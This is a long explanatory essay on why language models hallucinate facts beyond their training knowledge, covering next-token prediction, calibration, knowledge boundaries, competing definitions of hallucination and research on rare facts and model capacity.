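# Why language models hallucinate beyond what they know, and how this differs from seeing objects that are not there

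## How a language model stores facts and where its knowledge ends

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns many facts from the very large body of writing it is trained on, enough to name capitals and date battles without looking anything up. It also produces what researchers call hallucinations. Definitions vary, but they share the idea of fluent output, presented as fact, that is false about the world or unsupported by the input. A factual hallucination is false about the world and typically appears when the model answers from memory alone. Vision-language models, which receive images as well as text, have a similarly named failure called object hallucination, in which the model asserts that an object is in the picture when it is not.

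### Predicting the next token

A model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words ("tokenizer" might become "token" and "izer"). Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give it for classifiers in general, and next-token prediction is a classification task with the vocabulary as its classes. If z_k is the score of token k, its probability is

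p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only three candidates, scores of 3, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of −7, −8 and −9 give exactly the same result, because only the differences between scores count. So a network in which every candidate scores poorly still returns a full distribution that sums to 1, and usually one with a winner. The formula has no way of returning nothing.

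To write a sentence, the software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It can take the most probable token each time, or sample by drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Sampling is why the same question can get different answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

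Softmax also gives every token a probability above zero. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that a model will sometimes state a falsehood if it gives every string some probability. This is trivially true, but it leaves open the more important question of how often that happens.

### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts each next token in a passage, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers also known as its weights, to reduce the loss. As Guo and colleagues note, the expected loss is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Training therefore pushes the model to match the distribution of text in the corpus, without checking whether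 any sentence is true. This produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well answer, but it may also continue with more questions, as if it were writing a quiz.

Supervised fine-tuning makes the base model behave more like an assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as training on pairs of prompts and responses with the same next-token loss used to train the base model. The text is different, though, because developers choose examples that show how an assistant should reply. If some of those examples show the assistant declining to answer, the model can learn from them to decline.

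In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, something scores them, and training raises the probability of the responses that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a fixed rule, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct. A related method, direct preference optimisation, trains directly on pairs of a better and a worse response, without a separate reward model.

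Everything from fine-tuning onwards counts as post-training, and developers order its stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through their saved intermediate versions. OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference optimisation and had a further alignment stage at the end, while one line of OLMo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The boundary with pretraining can also be unclear. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the developers of OLMo 3 added mid-training and an extension to longer texts between pretraining and the first fine-tuning.

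### Facts without a list

Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored in its weights during training, as opposed to what it is given in the prompt. The standard way to measure it is the closed-book test, in which the model answers questions without any documents. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, fine-tuned Google's T5 models, which had learned by filling gaps in text, to answer questions in this way. Larger models held more knowledge, and on quiz questions from the TriviaQA test set, the version with 220 million parameters scored 29.1% while the version with 11 billion scored 50.1%. The researchers also acknowledged that the knowledge is stored in the parameters "in an inexplicable way", that nothing guarantees training will teach the model any particular fact, and that the model produces realistic-looking answers when it is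 unsure.

These facts come from the names and particulars in the training text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) provides a direct check by comparing models trained on anonymised text with counterparts trained on ordinary text. On LAMA, a collection of factual statements to complete, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had a closed-book accuracy of 34.7% when trained on ordinary text and 3.9% when trained on anonymised text.

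How the facts get in is easier to watch when researchers control every one of them. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes such as birthplace and employer. They tested each person with sentence patterns that the model had not seen for that person, so that reciting a memorised sentence would not help. Learning went through three phases:

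1. The model quickly learned how attribute values are distributed overall: which words are birthplaces, and how common each one is.
2. Performance then stopped improving, at exactly the level of an ideal model that knows those general statistics and nothing about any individual. The more people in the data, the longer this plateau lasted.
3. Only after that did the model begin to link particular people to particular attributes.

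These were small networks trained on artificial text, so we can't assume that commercial models follow the same timing. But the order of learning still shows that a model can fully learn what a birthplace looks like before it has stored anyone's birthplace.

This process produces no list of the facts learned. A database stores each fact as a row, and a query for a missing row returns nothing. In a language model, a fact is a tendency of the whole network to give certain tokens a high probability after certain others, and the same weights hold millions of these tendencies at once. Anyone who wants a list of the facts has to extract it by questioning the model. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and collected 101 million assertions about more than 2.9 million entities. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, built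 a collection of similar size from the later GPT-4.1 for $14,000. These collections record what the models answered, so an invented answer can enter them in the same way as a recalled one. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) examines whether the method captures a model's factual knowledge at all.

### The knowledge boundary

The knowledge boundary separates the questions a model can answer correctly from its parameters from those it cannot. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) instead separates the questions a model can answer *confidently* from the rest. This definition requires no answer key, but it would count a model as knowledgeable when it is confidently wrong, and these errors are the main problem.

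When a model's training data is public, researchers can check whether it contained a given fact. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched the 97 million documents used to pretrain nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pretraining corpus is public, for the answers to two standard sets of questions. Where the search found no supporting document, a model of 1.9 billion parameters answered correctly 0.8% of the time on one set and 1.5% on the other. Where a document did contain the answer, the same model scored 19.6% and 11.4%. The model therefore almost always failed without a supporting document in the corpus, and usually failed even with one. In all but the smallest models, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than fifty documents as for answers found in at most five.

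The edge of a model's knowledge is blurry, because a model may answer a question correctly in one wording and fail it in another. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, therefore defines nested boundaries. A piece of knowledge lies inside the outward boundary if the model gives the correct answer a probability above some threshold for every wording tested. It lies inside the wider parametric boundary if at least one possible wording would meet that threshold. Knowledge that humans have and the model lacks lies outside both. Testing can reveal only the outward boundary, because nobody can try every wording.

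A language model can fail to output a fact that is stored in its weights. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures a model's knowledge of a question by how often it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, and compares rankings based on the model's internal workings with rankings based on its visible output. In three open models, the internal score was higher, by a relative gap of 40% on average. In extreme cases, the internal ranking put the correct answer above every incorrect one, but the model did not produce it once in 1,000 samples. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports something similar for Llama 3 8B. On questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, the model's first choice was correct 17.2% of the time, while the correct answer was among its top five 57.9% of the time. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a question has only a handful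 of plausible answers, a model can get the right one into its top five without knowing anything about the case.

Correct answers are also uncertain evidence that a model has stored a fact. Asked where Astrid Lindgren was born, a model might say Sweden because it has stored the fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined 1,209 factual completions that GPT-2 XL, an older model, gets right and that researchers had often used to study recall. They judged that 510 probably rested on shortcuts of this kind, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised. Closed-book tests therefore count some guesses as knowledge, and they also miss some knowledge that the model never expresses.

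### Abstention and calibration

A model that does not know the answer to a question can still respond well by abstaining. *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, such as by saying "I don't know". It also allows for partial abstention, in which the model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions that have no answer, does not count a reply as an abstention if it answers the question as written without sufficient caveats.

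To abstain at the right times, a model needs some usable signal of how likely it is to be right. Calibration is the match between the confidence a model assigns to its answers and how often they are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence each, it is well calibrated at that level if 70 are right and overconfident if only 40 are. Guo and colleagues state the ideal for every confidence level p, which is that a proportion p of the answers given with that confidence should be correct.

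The expected calibration error summarizes how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 at 90% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0 and 0.30, so the error is 0.15. The confidence figures can come from token probabilities, from agreement among repeated samples, or from a percentage the model states in words, and these may disagree.

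A well-calibrated model can still give wrong answers. The one above gave 30, and if it stated every answer without expressing doubt, a reader could not tell which 30 were wrong.

### Where was Ilse Varnhout born?

Someone asks a language model in which town Ilse Varnhout, an invented bookbinder, was born. No document in the model's training data mentions her.

The model has learned the grammar of "She was born in" and that the name of a town comes next. It has probably also learned that names like hers go with towns in Belgium and the Netherlands, but it has not learned which town is hers. Suppose each possible reply is a single choice, with made-up probabilities of 12% for Ghent, 10% for "I don't know", 9% for Utrecht, 8% for Antwerp and smaller amounts for hundreds of other towns. Software that always takes the most probable reply will answer Ghent. Software that samples from these probabilities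 will name a town 90% of the time. If post-training raised "I don't know" to 40%, the first program would abstain, but the second would still name a town 60% of the time.

The 12% probability for Ghent might be well calibrated, since perhaps 12% of people with such names and such a description do come from there. The uncertainty is present in the distribution but not in the sentence, because "She was born in Ghent" reads the same whether its probability was 12% or 99%.

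Real models behave much like this. Saynova and colleagues observe that most language models cannot abstain by default, and may pick a token of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, without knowing the fact. In one of their examples, a model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with London because London often follows those words. They also gave three models generated names of people who do not exist, and looked for answers that ranked near the top across at least five rewordings of the question. For each model, they collected more than 8,000 such answers that matched a known shortcut. This count doesn't tell us how often models give such answers, but it does show that a model can answer consistently without recalling a fact.

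There is also evidence from inside a model that the type of answer and the particular answer have partly separate sources. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied a model called Pythia-2.8b and found components that, when the prompt asks for a capital, raise the scores of many cities at once, with little regard to which country it names. Other components contribute facts about the subject, and the contributions add up. For a name like Varnhout's, one would expect the push towards towns in general to arrive as usual, with little from the subject to single out the right one. (The researchers had preliminary signs that the separation is less clean in larger models.)

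The final distribution need not be as flat as the one made up for Varnhout, and a model that has learned real facts may give Ghent far more than 12%. In experiments with invented biographies, Zucchet and colleagues found that models began making overconfident predictions about people absent from their training data as soon as they acquired knowledge of individuals.

Why does a language model fill the gap when it can produce "I don't know"? And is a vision-language model that reports a dog in a photograph of an empty street failing in the same way? Varnhout's birthplace was never in the language model's training data, whereas the empty street was in the image the vision-language model received.

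## Unfaithful to a source and unfaithful to the world (2020–2025)

The researchers who first studied hallucination in generated text mostly worked with systems that were given a document, such as summarisers and translators, and by hallucination they meant text that the document did not support. Once language models began to answer questions from memory, the word also came to mean text that is wrong about the world. If a model with no document to work from says that Ilse Varnhout was born in Ghent, for example, the answer can only be wrong in this second sense. Researchers have not fully separated the two meanings since.

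The word "hallucination" is older than either meaning. According to Ji, Lee and colleagues in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), it first appeared in computer vision, where it had a somewhat positive sense. A program that turned a small, blurred image into a sharp one "hallucinated" the missing detail. Researchers later used the word for errors, such as a caption that mentions an object absent from the picture or a translation unrelated to the original sentence.

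### Summaries that add to the article

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) supplied much of the vocabulary that later surveys use. The researchers sampled 500 test articles from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, each paired with a one-sentence summary by the journalist who wrote the article. They collected five summaries of each sampled article, four from neural networks trained on XSum and one from the journalist. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries alongside its article and marked any words the article did not support, excluding paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article. The totals include only summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word in common.

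The annotators also sorted the hallucinations they marked into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information in the document, while an extrinsic hallucination adds information that is not there. One article was about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, and mentioned Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One system called Khan a "former London mayor", which is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office but does not describe him as a former mayor. Another system wrote about "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article.

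Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of summaries contained an intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination. Extrinsic hallucinations were far more common, appearing in 63% to 72% of summaries, compared with 17% to 20% for intrinsic ones. The usual automatic score, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, had a correlation below 0.2 with annotators' judgments of faithfulness, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem.

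Surprisingly, the journalists' own sentences did no better, with 76.9% containing something the article did not support. Those sentences introduce the article, so they often include a full name or a date that the rest of the text doesn't repeat. The journalist knows the name, but a network trained to imitate such sentences learns that a name belongs there even if it hasn't learned which name, much as a model can learn what birthplaces look like before it has stored anyone's. Imitation can't explain all of the systems' hallucinations, however, because only 7.4% of the journalists' sentences contained intrinsic hallucinations, less than half the rate of any system.

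To find out whether the additions were true, annotators checked the 1,869 machine summaries with marked words against the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. Of all the best system's summaries, 7.8% were unfaithful to the article but true, compared with 2.6% for the worst system. Across the four systems, about 6% of the summaries with an extrinsic hallucination were true, so Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were false.

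That conclusion is a little too strong, because the annotators judged whole summaries. One summary (from a fifth system, left out of the human study) correctly dated the mayoral election to 2016, a year the article never gives, but also invented a politician called Zac Goldwin. Such a summary counts as false, so its true addition is not counted. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) avoids this by labelling each name, date or other entity separately as not hallucinated, factually hallucinated or non-factually hallucinated.

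The best system was the only one of the four that had been pretrained. It produced true but unsupported summaries 7.8% of the time, compared with 4.6% for a very similar network that started from random weights, and it was also more faithful to the articles. So parametric knowledge seems to have helped in both respects, though most of the pretrained system's additions were still false. Maynez and colleagues accepted additions that were true and improved the summary, but acknowledged that the field had no consensus on this.

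### From the article to the world

In their survey, Ji and colleagues define hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and treat faithfulness as its opposite. They use factuality for a separate property, agreement with world knowledge. Some earlier researchers had used "factual" to mean agreement with the source, which made it a synonym of "faithful". The survey's definition has some odd results when applied strictly. If a model reproduces a real person's phone number from its training data, Ji and colleagues count this as a form of hallucination because the number was not in the input, even though it is correct.

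The definition also fits question answering badly, because there may be no source. Ji and colleagues noted that researchers in that area were treating world knowledge as the source. This changes the meaning of "unfaithful to the source" to "false".

The next influential survey made this shift official. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, argued that the older categories suited systems built for one task, whereas people now put open-ended questions to general assistants, whose hallucinations are mostly factual errors. They therefore divided hallucinations into two new types:

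- **Factuality hallucination** is a conflict with real-world facts, or a claim that nobody can verify. A model might credit Thomas Edison with the telephone, or report that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.
- **Faithfulness hallucination** is a departure from the user's instruction or the supplied text, or a contradiction within the answer. If a passage says that the Nile rises in the Great Lakes region and the summary says it rises in mountain ranges, the summary is unfaithful to the passage. If a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital is Paris, the reply is true but ignores the instruction.

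The two pairs of terms do not correspond one to one. "Nigel Goldsmith" is extrinsic in the older scheme, and it is both a factuality and a faithfulness hallucination in the newer one. Some later surveys use both schemes and blur them. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source document, but their example is a model that names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. That answer contradicts the "ground truth", but the example mentions no document. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the number of overlapping schemes as a sign that the field is still working out its categories. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the division into factuality and faithfulness.

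### Falsehoods learned from the web

A model can also be wrong because it has learned its training data well. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguished two reasons a language model may state a falsehood. The model may not have learned enough, as when GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the answer is 152,643). Or the falsehood may be what the training text makes likely, in which case the paper called it an imitative falsehood.

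Their test has 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, that they expected some people to get wrong. They tried an initial batch on the largest GPT-3 model and threw out the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without trying them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" passed. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative.

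Larger models generally did worse. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative. The largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models had recalled more facts in closed-book tests, so it makes sense that they would recall more superstitions too.

The questions were partly selected to defeat GPT-3, so their wording might have been awkward. Lin and colleagues tested this by changing one to three words in each question, which kept its form but turned it into ordinary trivia or common sense. Larger models did better on these versions. On the original questions, larger models were also less truthful in another family that had played no part in the selection. These results are good evidence for imitation, although they do not rule out other weaknesses connected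 with the meaning of the questions.

TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. The models first tested on it had little or no training as assistants, and its questions have since entered training data. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, judged the test saturated for this reason and found errors in its answer key. One answer in the key is that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, which was not true while Thailand had decriminalised it. They also examined how the popular multiple-choice version scored a large Llama model, and found more than 200 items, about a quarter of the test, where an answer marked wrong might have been correct. The distinction between failing to learn and learning a falsehood doesn't depend on these scores.

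### Measuring against the training data

Ziwei Ji, the lead author of the 2022 survey, also co-wrote *HalluLens*, which tries to separate hallucination from factual error again. *HalluLens* defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input. It calls agreement with the world factuality, and treats it as a different problem that needs different tests. An intrinsic hallucination still conflicts with the input, but an extrinsic one is now inconsistent with the training data and neither supported nor refuted by the input.

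Bang and colleagues illustrate the scheme with three cases. In the first, a user asks a model in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and the model, whose training data ends in September 2023, names Tokyo. The answer is false because Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it matches the training data, so it is not a hallucination. In the second, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place *according to the document*, and the model says Paris. The answer is true but contradicts the document, so it is an intrinsic hallucination. The third case is an extrinsic hallucination, in which a model describes the unique collection of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist.

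This definition usefully separates failures with different remedies. A model can stop hallucinating about Storyhouse by declining to describe it, without learning anything, but a model that still names Tokyo needs newer information. The definition is hard to apply, however, because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. *HalluLens* gets around this with two kinds of questions. Some are drawn from Wikipedia, on the assumption that every major model was trained on it, and others are about things that do not exist, which no training data could have described.

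The results for GPT-4o, a commercial model released in 2024, show how much depends on the reference:

- On a public leaderboard for summaries, an automatic checker found 1.5% of its output inconsistent with the source article.
- On short questions drawn from Wikipedia, 45% of the answers it attempted were wrong, and it declined only 4% of the questions.
- Asked about invented animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, it treated them as real 66% of the time. For invented businesses, events and products the figure was 19%.

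These percentages show that a model can be almost perfectly faithful to an article and still give many false answers from memory. They don't show which problem is worse, because they count different things and the Wikipedia questions deliberately include obscure pages. Llama 3.1 405B, another model of that period, got a smaller share of the Wikipedia answers it attempted wrong (27%), but it declined 57% of the questions.

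The definition has a weakness, though. Bang and colleagues do not count a claim as a hallucination if *any* part of the training data supports it, and a corpus taken from the web supports many falsehoods, including some that other pages in it refute. A model could invent a claim that happens to match an obscure forum post, and by this rule it would not have hallucinated. The *HalluLens* tests avoid this problem because they never search the training data, but this also means that they do not quite measure what the definition describes.

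*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) separates hallucination from factuality and credits the argument to Augenstein and colleagues (2024). But not everyone has adopted the new scheme, so a reader who sees the phrase "hallucination rate" still has to find out what the researchers compared the output with.

### The dispute over the word

Some critics would drop the word "hallucination". In psychology, it means a perception without a stimulus, and a language model answering from memory perceives nothing. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has objected that the word anthropomorphises software and makes plain errors sound like quirks. One alternative is "confabulation", the clinical term for filling a gap in memory with invented material, without intending to deceive. It is a closer analogy for what happens with Varnhout's birthplace, but it also comes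 from human psychology, and it doesn't fit a summary that garbles an article.

In a 2024 paper in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed calling the output of language models "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike a bullshitter, a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. On their account, language models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs", so even their true statements are true by accident.

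This describes the pretraining loss well, since that loss does not depend on whether the text is true. It is less useful as a name for the errors, because it also applies to correct answers. "By accident" also seems too strong for a model that has stored a fact and recalls it reliably. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which a model's internal activity carries information about whether its statements are true, even when the output is false. "Hallucination" remains the usual term in the technical literature.

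### Four references that can come apart

Most of the disagreement disappears once people specify what a model's output is unfaithful to. The four main possibilities are a source text, such as the article behind a summary; the prompt, meaning what the user asked the model to do; the training data; and the world. For a vision-language model, an image takes the place of the source text. Many errors conflict with several of these at once, but the following cases do not.

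| Case | Supported by the source text? | Follows the prompt? | Supported by the training data? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True addition:** a summary gives the year of an election, which the article omits | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| **Copied falsehood:** a document puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and the answer repeats it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Learned misconception:** smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck | No source | Yes | Yes | No |
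| **Outdated fact:** Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics, according to a model asked in late 2024 | No source | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Lucky guess:** a model names a birthplace it never learned, and is right | No source | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Invention:** a model describes a bookshop that does not exist | No source | Yes | No | No |
| **Ignored instruction:** a model answers a question that it should have translated | No source | No | Yes | Yes |

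The invention is the only case that nearly every definition that can apply without a source text counts as a hallucination. Ji and colleagues would count the true addition to the source as a hallucination, but not the falsehood copied from it. Huang and colleagues include learned misconceptions and outdated facts, while Bang and colleagues exclude both.

Lucky guesses are the hardest case to classify. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, counts a correct statement as a hallucination if no training example supports it, on the grounds that the model had no basis for it. The idea is reasonable, but the formula is too strict because it tests each training example separately. If one document says that a woman was born in a certain village and another says that the village is in Belgium, neither alone supports the statement that she was born in Belgium. A model that correctly combined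 the two would be hallucinating by this formula. *HalluLens* has the opposite problem, because its tests accept any correct answer, however the model arrived at it.

"Unfaithful" has one more use, in which the reference is the model's own computation. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers call that reasoning unfaithful if it does not reflect the process that produced the answer. A chain can be unfaithful in this sense even if every step is true and consistent with the others. What Huang and colleagues call logical inconsistency is different because readers can see it in the text, as when the working correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then gives x = 3.

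### Falsehood and the knowledge boundary

Answering beyond its knowledge boundary is one way a model can make a false statement about the world. Such an answer isn't always false, because a guess such as Ghent can be right.

A model can also say something false about a question that lies inside its knowledge boundary. Suppose it has learned that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics, but it repeats as fact a document's claim that Mars did. It can make errors from memory too, even when its weights hold the right fact.

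Misconceptions and outdated facts are less straightforward. A model that has learned only the superstition about mirrors is beyond its boundary when someone asks about them, because the training data supplied a wrong answer, whereas for Varnhout it supplied none. The outdated answer was correct when the model learned it, and the question moved outside the boundary because the world changed.

The difference affects which errors abstention can prevent. A model that lacks a fact might give low probabilities to many rival answers, and training could teach it to say "I don't know" when that happens. But if it has learned a falsehood from thousands of web pages, it may give that falsehood a high probability every time, so its probabilities would give no sign that it should abstain.

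## Rare facts and the edge of a model's knowledge (2022–2026)

A language model will probably say Florence when asked where Dante was born, but it may name an Italian city more or less at random when asked about a minor poet of the same century. The obvious explanation is that the web mentions Dante's birthplace far more often, and two groups of researchers tested this in 2022. Later experiments showed that the explanation is more complicated, because a model has limited room for facts and sometimes fails to produce a fact it has stored.

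### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran software over 2.1 terabytes of public training text to identify the people, places and things mentioned in each document. For each quiz question, they then counted the documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence, even if it doesn't say he was born there. The researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

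Accuracy rose with the number of documents that mentioned the pair. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents did, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Counts of just one of the two entities predicted accuracy less well. Among questions whose pair appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of pages about the question's subject alone did not predict accuracy. A model can therefore be trained on many pages about a person without learning where that person was born.

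Questions about rare facts are harder for models only when the models have to answer from memory. People who had the right Wikipedia page in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did models when the researchers put the right paragraph in the prompt.

In the most convincing test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then grouped questions by how many relevant documents C4 contained, chose 100 from each group, deleted every document relevant to the chosen questions (about 30% of C4) and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had once had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those that had had few, because the first model was already failing them. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall,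 but this effect seems too small to explain the sharp drop.

Adding more web text would not necessarily help. The researchers ranked quiz questions by document count in five separate collections, and the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is rare in one crawl of the web tends to be rare in the others too. (Kalai and colleagues have since built a theorem on the extreme case, facts that appear in training exactly once.)

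### Where larger models helped

Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't count how many documents mention a subject. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead used monthly Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often people write about something. They took facts of 16 types, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, from the public database Wikidata and turned them into a test of 14,000 questions called PopQA. It includes many more obscure subjects than earlier tests.

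GPT-3, then among the largest models, answered 35% of PopQA questions correctly. The ten models tested did better on popular subjects for almost every type of fact, but their accuracy on questions about which country something belongs to was high and had no clear link to popularity. A model can often guess a country from a name, as it might guess Belgium for Ilse Varnhout.

Larger models were more accurate mainly on popular subjects, such as those with more than 10,000 page views a month. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses.

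Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in parameters. The gain was so small, though, that matching human accuracy would have taken more than 10^18 parameters, a million times as many as a trillion-parameter model has. I would not read this as a forecast for later models, because it extends a trend from models that mostly went through their training text about once, and the number of times text is repeated in training matters a great deal.

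The two findings are compatible if size helps most with facts just beyond what a model already knows. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, offers some support for this with a test of 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. In a fit to the results of 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 30 percentage points at the fourth level, 7 at the easiest, where even small models did well, and 2 at the most obscure. But some of this pattern comes from how Li built the test. Li assigned questions to levels according to which of six reference models could answer them, and dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller reference model had succeeded where a larger one failed.

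### How much a parameter can hold

On the real web, nobody knows exactly how many facts there are or how often a model has seen each one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got around this by inventing people, as Zucchet and colleagues later did, and training models on their biographies. (This is Yuanzhi Li, not the Bojie Li who wrote *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.)

They measured knowledge in bits. If a birthplace is equally likely to be any of 200 cities, recording it takes log₂ 200 bits, or about 7.6. Each invented person also had a birth date, university, subject, employer and a place of work determined by the employer. By their figures, recording one person takes about 48 bits, not counting the name. A model's capacity ratio is the number of bits it has learned divided by its number of parameters.

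The ratio was about 2 bits per parameter across models of many sizes and shapes when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training. At that rate, the information about one person takes up the equivalent of 24 parameters. With only 100 exposures, the ratio fell to about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of the fact in any wording, so a single pass through a large corpus can include many exposures to a popular fact and only one to a rare fact.

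A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. One reason much larger models still failed on PopQA is that ordinary training text is much messier than a set of biographies. When the researchers mixed seven parts useless text with one part useful text, and kept each useful fact at 100 exposures, capacity for the useful facts dropped by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures it dropped by a factor of only 1.3, so useless text mostly harms the storage of rarer facts.

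When useful text began with a special token, much like putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, the loss at 100 exposures fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model learned during training, without explicit instruction, that text with this marker was worth storing.

The figure of 2 bits comes from artificial text in which every fact is independent of the others, so it is more useful for understanding what limits storage than for calculating what a commercial model knows. Independence also matters outside artificial text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model of finite size has to compress what it learns, so its errors are concentrated in arbitrary details such as specific dates. A model can learn one rule for forming English plurals and apply it to thousands of nouns, but no rule gives the year a museum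 opened.

A model would need only about four parameters to store the birthplace of a real but obscure bookbinder. It would most likely fail to learn this fact because its training text mentioned it too few times.

### Stored facts that a question fails to reach

Models trained on "A is B" often can't answer "What is B?" Berglund and colleagues documented this failure, known as the reversal curse, in 2024. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the example of a model that can say the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but may still fail when asked which famous band played their first gig there.

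Next-token training offers one explanation for why a model may recall a fact in one direction but not the other. A sentence that begins with Oasis and ends with the Boardwalk trains the model to predict the club from the band. It doesn't directly train the model to predict the band from the club, because the band's name comes first. Unlike a database row, which can be searched from either column, the weights learn the association in the order the text used. Other researchers attribute the problem to training dynamics or imbalanced data, and these explanations could all be partly right.

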